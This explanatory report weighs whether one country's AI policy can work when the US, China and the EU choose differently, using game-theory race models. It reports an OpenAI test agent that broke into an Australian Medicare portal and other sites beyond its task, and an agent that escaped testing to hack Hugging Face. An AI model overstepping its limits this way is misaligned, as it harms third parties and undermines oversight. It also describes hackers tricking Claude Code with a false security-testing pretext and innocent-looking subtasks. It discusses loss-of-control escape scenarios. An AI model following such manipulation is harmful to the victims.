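# Can one country's AI policy produce good outcomes when other major powers choose differently?

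## The question, and what the major powers are doing

A country's AI policy is the set of laws, spending, voluntary agreements and trade measures with which its government tries to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Governments make this policy for their own territory, but when a company in one country trains a model, customers in a hundred others may use it and a rival's engineers may study how it works. A policy's results therefore depend partly on what other governments choose. This is most true of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all the systems at or near that level.

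How far can one state's AI policy secure good outcomes when rival powers choose differently? The answer depends largely on what "good" means, and people often disagree because they have different goals in mind. One goal is to protect a country's own residents, for instance from fraud or unsafe products. Another is to maintain the country's military or market position relative to other states. A third is to lower the risk to the whole world, including from dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes human control.

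A policy can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. If a government bans AI systems that score job applicants, its residents gain protection at once, whatever happens abroad, but the country's standing and the risk to the world hardly change. Publishing a strong open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, helps the country's position by winning users abroad, but nobody can recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop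 it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a defended one. Still, the British institute warned that the cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two groups at neighbouring tables in a small restaurant can each talk quietly or loudly, and loud talk at one table makes conversation harder at the other. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who chose the action.

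We can score the evening for one group from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), based on the diners' tastes, which both groups share.

| What happens | Score if the groups like being loud | Score if the groups would rather not shout |
|---|---|---|
| Both talk quietly | 3 | 4 |
| This group is loud, the other quiet | 4 | 3 |
| Both are loud | 2 | 2 |
| This group is quiet, the other loud | 1 | 1 |

If both groups like being loud, each does better by shouting, whatever the other does. A group that shouts gets 4 instead of 3 beside a quiet table, and 2 instead of 1 beside a loud one. So both shout and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both tables to shout.

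Groups that would rather not shout have the same scores, but with the top two swapped, and their restaurant can end up quiet or loud. A group beside a quiet table gets 4 for staying quiet and 3 for shouting, so the quiet lasts. A group beside a loud table gets 2 for shouting and 1 for staying quiet, so the noise lasts too. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each group expects its neighbours to do. This is a coordination game. With either set of tastes, a loud restaurant is a coordination failure, because all the groups would prefer the quiet they could reach together, but none can escape the noise by acting alone.

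The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game, reassurance is enough, because a group that trusts its neighbours to stay quiet doesn't want to shout. In the prisoner's dilemma, a group gains by shouting even when it is certain its neighbours will stay quiet, so somebody has to change the scores, perhaps a waiter who moves loud groups to the terrace. States have no such authority above them. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about which column of the table describes states.

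### What Washington, Beijing and Brussels have chosen

Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Its opening describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan mostly proposes removing barriers to innovation and cutting regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects statements by officials who reason the same way. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour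 matches what people want from it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has also warned against falling behind China, so the race framing is not limited to Republicans.

The main federal response to safety worries is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use, on the same day, in place of "artificial intelligence".) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

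1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the danger that a model breaks into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
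4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary, though its design is respectable on paper and close to how banks check their own books. It creates no new regulatory requirements, carries no penalty for a company that skips a layer, and puts no limit on how fast anyone may develop a stronger model. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for later laws. The United States combines light rules at home with heavier measures abroad, chiefly restrictions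 on China's access to advanced chips.

Chinese policy includes more binding law and less talk of a race. A 2017 national plan made AI a pillar of national strength, and regulations on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition followed. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, attributes these rules to a wish to balance economic development with social stability. Graylin, a businessman with 35 years' experience building technology companies' operations in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese models go through government review before their public release. However, the 2023 generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps in-house.

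Beijing puts much of its effort into getting AI widely used across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under its "AI Plus" programme for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies also give away much of their best work as open-weight models. Graylin attributes this more to business motives than to state direction: Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan a few days after the American plan. It proposes a governance system built through the United Nations, an international safety framework, and help for developing countries that want to build and govern AI. The proposals are vaguer than those in the American plan, and Beijing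 gives up little by making them so long as nobody takes them up.

The European Union has the broadest law of the three and few frontier developers. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and respect copyright law. Providers of the largest models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until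 August 2027 to comply. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, which is one reason American politicians cite it as a warning. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, contrasted outpacing China in innovation with imposing burdensome "European style regulations" on developers.

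Despite these differences, none of the three powers caps the pace of frontier development. The Chinese and European rules set conditions for releasing a model to users. They mostly do not cover a laboratory that trains a far more capable system and keeps it for internal use. In the United States, only the voluntary accord applies to such a laboratory.

### How far apart the best models are

American companies lead, but estimates of their lead vary. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A newer Epoch AI comparison, covering the period since January 2026, puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for the national gap because the strongest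 open-weight models are Chinese. A US government evaluation in April estimated a larger gap, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

Kimi K3 cast doubt on these figures in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a web page. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But the government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on cyber tasks. On the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that required a working exploit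 of a browser component, it never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most severe outcome. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

The same split explains much of the optimism in Chinese sources. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, from about 15 percent early in the year. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. But when two models both score near the top of a test, a three-point difference can represent months of work, and the American lead shows on harder tasks. In the same article, a Chinese expert admits weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

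The most recent reports suggest a wider gap. On 27 November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. A day earlier, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) described delays at two leading Chinese companies, citing people familiar with the matter. Z.AI had missed its November date for a flagship model of roughly three trillion parameters. Moonshot expected the six months between its major releases to become a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power. A range of four to nine months is about as precise as the evidence allows for December 2026, and it covers only released models, since nobody outside the companies can compare the unreleased ones.

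The gap between American and Chinese AI would also change if the United States changed speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Schaeffer and tilmanr (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, through means that include smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to draw on, so today's gap can't simply be read as the time the United States could wait without losing its lead.

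### Whether Beijing is racing, and for what

Many American officials assume that China, like the United States, is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people. Graylin thinks they are wrong. He says Washington is racing towards AGI while Chinese companies spread "good enough" AI through factories, hospitals and phones. He points to ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users, and to Alibaba's Qwen models, which have been downloaded over 700 million times. China also accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. His strongest evidence is about chips, because a government that mainly wanted to reach AGI first would be unlikely to restrict purchases of the best hardware on offer. When Washington allowed Nvidia to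 sell its H200 processors to China, the Chinese government made its own companies seek approval to buy them, and when Graylin wrote, there were signs that none had been sold.

But it might if it expected a long contest and wanted its own chip industry to survive it. Graylin notes that Beijing has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips. The companies' conduct also looks much more like racing than the government's does. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, declared artificial superintelligence the company's ultimate goal in September 2025. Moonshot and Z.AI have moved to models of around three trillion parameters, a size that makes little sense for a firm content with "good enough". Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Arbel and Tokson recount.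 Companies go to such trouble to get close to the frontier, but being close also sells products, so this doesn't prove that they are pursuing superintelligence.

The two bodies of evidence concern different actors. Adoption is the Chinese state's better-documented priority, while several Chinese companies are visibly pushing for the frontier. Graylin concedes that the state can redirect those companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. China is also short of advanced chips and can't yet lead at the frontier, which gives it good reason to concentrate on adoption whatever its long-term preference. Its present behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with more computing power.

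Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI competition a "race", regardless of what China wants. They see no finish line, only a continuing accumulation of capabilities in which leads fade. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish its methods, but DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but these depend on factories and tacit manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software. They argue that the only lasting way to "win" would be to use a temporary lead to disable or subjugate the other side.

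Their case is persuasive for AI that improves at a steady pace, but weaker for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors so that a small lead compounds. Arbel and Tokson consider this possibility but doubt it, because they expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. If the returns hold up for even a year or two, though, a lead of several months could become decisive, and there would be something close to a finish line after all.

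Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, make a related complaint from game theory. They argue that a race is for something only one party can enjoy, whereas any number of people can run the same open-weight model. They prefer the stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Their stag represents partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes by either side and partly the gains from trade. The comparison works well for commerce but less well for military superiority, which by definition two rivals cannot both have. Graylin similarly treats the commercial market as a repeated stag hunt and national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his version, however, the stag is superintelligence, and he warns that the United States is hunting it alone. A lone hunter can't catch a stag, but nobody has shown that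 a lone country can't build superintelligence. If one can, the comparison fails for superintelligence, the case that matters most.

The dispute matters for policy because a race model fits only if both sides value arriving first. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, an American slowdown would not give it a prize it was seeking, and American haste would guard against a threat that didn't exist. If both governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the other, each has a reason to hurry even if that makes the technology less safe. Fear of being second is enough, even if neither wants to dominate. Arbel and Tokson describe how this fear can grow as each side sees the other's investment as hostile and responds by investing more. China's aims are therefore partly a response to American conduct, and a Chinese government with no present interest in superintelligence could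 develop one if it took "Winning the Race" literally.

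## How AI harms cross borders, and what a state can stop on its own

A country can stay out of the AI contest between the United States and China and still be harmed by AI built abroad. Australia has no frontier AI developer, yet its government spent the last months of 2026 dealing with what an American company's AI system had done to one of its websites. How much a government can do about such harm depends mostly on how it reaches the country.

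*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and misalignment when a system pursues something its developers did not want. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power, arise as AI spreads through an economy, without any one person or system misbehaving. Systemic harms cross borders through trade and competition, much as earlier industrial changes did. Misuse and misalignment are easier to trace, and governments have more specific measures against them.

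### Misuse from abroad

Someone in one country can use a model hosted in a second to attack a victim in a third, so that only the attack crosses the victim's border. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic, an American company, reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only at a handful of decision points in each operation. The hackers got into a small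 number of their targets, though they were slowed down because the model made up some of its findings.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts and alerted victims and the authorities. It does not offer Claude in China, but that rule had not kept the group out. Most of these details come from the company alone, and some security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces for other defenders to check. Still, the case shows that when a company hosts the model, the company and any government with authority over it can cut off access. Victims' governments without that authority could only make the targets harder to break into.

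Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes AI as an "unprecedented" threat. *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 percent more than before, and that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea targeted Australia and its allies. The rise in warnings is a poor measure of how much AI has added to the threat, because an agency that gets better at spotting attacks will also issue more warnings.

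People abroad can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, with no hosting company to monitor their use or close their accounts. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A criminal in Lisbon can run Kimi K3 as easily as one in Beijing. Only the developer's own government can act before the model is published. Afterwards, other governments can forbid local companies to host or use it, but these bans mainly affect people who obey the law.

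They can still act on whatever a misuser has to do next, such as finding an unpatched server or ordering DNA. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, defenders with access to the closed models also have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can find them with an open model. This delay helps only countries whose agencies patch within weeks rather than a year.

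### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

AI can also cause harm across borders without an attacker. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Even if its developer gave it a harmless task, an agent can go beyond what it was allowed to do and cause harm in another country through ordinary web traffic.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding the figure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a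 national health statistics agency.

Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from the national health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Still looking for the number it had originally wanted to find, it read internal files and source code, retrieved aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records. The company's models had also used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system and pulled configuration data and logs from a crime-mapping site in New South Wales.

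The Australian government did not learn of this until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. In July, another OpenAI agent had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported at the time. OpenAI then began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach.

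OpenAI told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. On 10 September it emailed a notice about a "security vulnerability" to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email. The notice was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's public statement later that month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed them among the things the model had retrieved. The statement apologised for both the access and the response.

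News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had no record of the incident for the first 54 days and then waited another 29 to report it. The Australian government took the last nine. A legal duty to report promptly would mainly have shortened the 29-day delay. Shortening the first 54 days would have required better monitoring at OpenAI, an American company, or an Australian agency that detected the intruder itself. The published timeline gives no sign that Services Australia did.

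Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor. On 10 November he announced an AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would require companies to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior". The regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not yet set the penalties and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

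*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), judges the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticises the government's own response. Australia had built and tested its incident procedures for malicious attacks, and officials were slow to see the wider importance of a break-in that nobody had intended.

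The reviewers want the government to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and to seek staff exchanges with frontier developers, because the developers know most about what their models do. They also want it to keep encouraging those companies to set up research and training in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. A company with offices and data centres in a country has more to lose there, but a government that has courted that investment may also be slower to punish the company.

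### Loss of control over a powerful system

OpenAI could stop its agent, read the logs and block its internet access. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a system on which none of these measures would work. They argue that recursive self-improvement could put AI as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, perhaps within a short time. If its developers then lost control of it, the country that built it would be no safer than any other. Such a system might copy itself onto foreign servers, or its effects might cross the border in physical form, such as a pathogen. In either case, a foreign government could do very little. Only the state where the developer operates can limit what companies build or how they test it.

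Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would go that far, and Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who say that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. If the danger is real, though, Australia's response to the Medicare breach would not work for it. Australia suffered a small harm, studied it and is now writing a law. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery from existential ones that do not, and no government could legislate after an existential catastrophe.

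### How national efforts combine

Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and through cooperation. The effect on the world's total risk depends on how one country's efforts combine with everyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three ways this can happen in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett later applied them to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

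For some problems, the result depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air helps the climate equally whichever country cut it, but each government is tempted to leave the cost to others.

Sometimes the result depends on whoever makes the weakest effort. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the stretch of dike along his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so building higher elsewhere doesn't help. Barrett's example is disease eradication. Smallpox threatened every country as long as it circulated in one, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In such cases a state gains nothing by being far more careful than its neighbours, but it can gain a lot by paying for them to catch up, which is how rich countries helped to end smallpox.

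Sometimes the best single effort is enough. If one country deflects an asteroid, every other country is safe without doing anything.

Suppose two countries develop frontier AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the total risk is 19 percent. One country then cuts its own risk to 1 percent.

| How efforts combine | Calculation after the cut | Total risk |
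|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 1 − (0.99 × 0.90) | 10.9% |
| Only the weaker effort counts | 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) | 19% |
| One country's discovery protects both | 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) | about 2% |

If efforts add up, the cut lowers the total risk by a little over eight percentage points, and even a perfectly safe country could not bring the total below its rival's 10 percent. If only the weaker effort counts, the cut achieves nothing, because the rival's lower standard determines the danger in both countries. If the careful country has found a defence that works everywhere, the cut lowers the risk as much as if both countries had made it.

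The result also depends on how much risk each country contributes. If the leader contributes a 15 percent risk and the follower 5 percent, the total is again about 19 percent, but the leader can lower it to about 6 percent by cutting its own risk to 1 percent. If a reckless rival contributes 50 percent, a careful country that cuts its own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the total only from 55 percent to 50.5 percent. A state without frontier developers has almost no risk of its own to cut.

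This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two countries' risks are independent. American and Chinese companies use similar training methods, so one hidden flaw might cause a catastrophe in either country. In the extreme case, the two dangers coincide completely and the total risk is the larger of the two, so it starts at 10 percent and stays there when one country cuts its share to 1 percent. Shared flaws can therefore turn a problem in which efforts add up into one in which only the weakest effort counts. The example also holds the rival's share fixed, though a rival that is racing may respond to restraint by changing its share.

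AI dangers only partly fit these types. The total harm from agent accidents is the sum of the harm each company's agents cause, so if OpenAI's agents stop breaking into websites, there will be fewer break-ins whatever other companies' agents do. Open-weight release is mostly a weakest-effort problem, since one publication supplies the whole world. A country that holds back a dangerous model only delays its spread until someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent. Model theft is similar, because a thief will target the least secure laboratory that has the desired capability.

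Loss of control is harder to classify. It looks like a weakest-effort problem because a single escaped system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But if each laboratory runs its own separate risk of an escape, every laboratory that becomes safer lowers the total risk, so the efforts add up. A more hopeful view is that well-behaved AI systems in one country could contain a rogue system from another. If so, the best single effort would matter most, which would be a reason for the most careful country to stay ahead. Nobody has shown that such containment would work against a system more capable than the systems containing it.

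The remedies raise a similar dispute. A discovery in safety research, such as a reliable way to train a model not to deceive, looks like a best single effort, because one team can find it and everyone can copy it. But everyone also has to use it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive, a developer under competitive pressure may leave it out, and the world again depends on its least careful developer. The 2 percent in the table is realistic for a software fix that costs almost nothing to install, but optimistic for alignment.

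### Defending a country against foreign-made harm

A country can patch its software, meaning install updates that close known flaws, without any foreign government's consent, and patching works against any attacker who relies on those flaws. The clearest evidence predates current AI systems. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which Western governments later blamed on North Korea, disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected organisation in the health service was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems (*Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, 2017).

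AI shortens the time defenders have to respond to cyber attacks. According to Cyber Daily, Australia's Department of Home Affairs has told agencies that frontier AI is compressing attacks from days to hours, and intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes group (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have advised faster patching for the same reason. Official Australian guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, advises boards to accept brief outages and the occasional bad patch so that repairs can be made faster. Officials accepted such outages in October, when they took several government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers had used AI to find flaws in PHP, a common programming language. In that case AI helped defenders, and the discovery was useful to every country, but only on servers whose owners installed the repair.

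Officials disagree somewhat about how much agencies need AI for cyber defence. Home Affairs advises that agencies can stay protected without the most advanced models, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The rapid review also treats the security basics as essential but calls for more use of AI in defence. There is little evidence yet of results from either approach, and the record on the basics is not encouraging. In 2024, two years before the breach, auditors found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. Patching is also limited because nobody can install a fix for a flaw that no defender has found.

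For biological misuse, the comparable measure is screening DNA orders. A model may help someone plan an engineered pathogen, but that person will probably still need to buy genetic material. Many suppliers check who the customer is and compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. This screening can be poor. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test in which, with the FBI's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

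The software that screens orders for synthetic DNA can improve quickly. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that many of the new versions slipped past the screening software. After they worked with the software's makers on an update, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still be harmful. One team's fix could protect every supplier that installed it. But a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and that supplier may be in another country. A government can narrow this gap by requiring its own laboratories to buy only from companies that screen, which gives foreign suppliers a commercial reason to do so. This rule doesn't stop a private buyer from smuggling in a small package.

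Incident reporting is less burdensome than either and would achieve less. It lets the victim of a breach fix the flaw and lets other possible victims check for the same one, but it can't undo the breach. In the Medicare case, prompt reporting would have given Services Australia about a month more to fix a flaw that anyone else could have found in the meantime. But a duty to report covers only what a developer has noticed, and developers have some reason not to look for incidents that would embarrass them. Sharing such reports between rival governments would also require an agreed channel, which no national law can create.

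Liability is meant to give companies a reason to check what their models do. It is not clear that OpenAI broke any Australian law in June, and Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether that was why the company had avoided charges. The rapid review suggests a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence suits incidents involving AI agents well because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had intended a break-in.

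However, the threat only works against a defendant with something to lose in the country. It will not deter a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous user of an open-weight model, and no fine could cover the damage of a global catastrophe, because the damage would exceed the company's entire worth. In the case that prompted the proposal, the model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere. Australia's planned standards would still reach OpenAI because it sells other products there, so the government can threaten its access to the market. If a laboratory with no customers in Australia had run the same test, its agent could have entered the same portal, and the new regulator would have had no way to fine the laboratory.

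## Why states race even when they would all prefer to slow down

Australia can only react to what foreign laboratories do, but the United States and China could each slow down their own. If frontier AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, each country might prefer that both slow down. Since 2013, researchers have built small mathematical models to explain why that preference may not be enough to make them do so. Some models imply that it is in neither country's interest to slow down, while others imply that each should slow down even if its rival doesn't. The models disagree mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

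### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. Enmity runs from 0, for teams that don't mind who wins, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

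Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − 0.2. Overtaking gives the trailing team about s − 0.2, while staying behind gives it (1 − enmity) × s. The leader has to cut its safety until the other team no longer gains by overtaking, which happens when s equals the lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and at 0.2 or less the leader can choose complete safety. The leader would prefer to be careful, and cuts safety only because the other team could overtake it by doing the same.

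Extra teams can raise the danger because the gap between the top two tends to shrink as more teams join. This effect is strongest where taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the Precipice* also shows, surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind also knows how small a cut in safety would put it ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands only somewhat improves its chances by cutting safety.

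Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same problem for states building a dangerous military technology, with more mixed results. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut corners if they find they are close. The paper found that, on balance, openness about capabilities usually lowers the danger but raises it in very decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

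If they are right, the arguments over how many months China is behind can do harm. A report that the gap has closed could make both governments less careful, particularly if they believe a small lead would decide the contest.

### The RAND model

Governments must also decide whether to hurry at all, which is a simpler choice than how much effort to put into safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reduces this choice to four numbers.

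Two states each choose a cautious or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one reaches AGI first. Being first is worth A. Being second is worth B, which is smaller but still positive because the second state can adopt the technology too. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either state accelerates, both lose c, the expected damage from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

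The last two columns show the payoffs for the example values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| What happens | One state's expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| This state accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| This state is cautious alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a state's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This increases its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 with these numbers, but accelerating also reduces that payoff by c. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, a state gains by accelerating whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 1, both states accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both were cautious.

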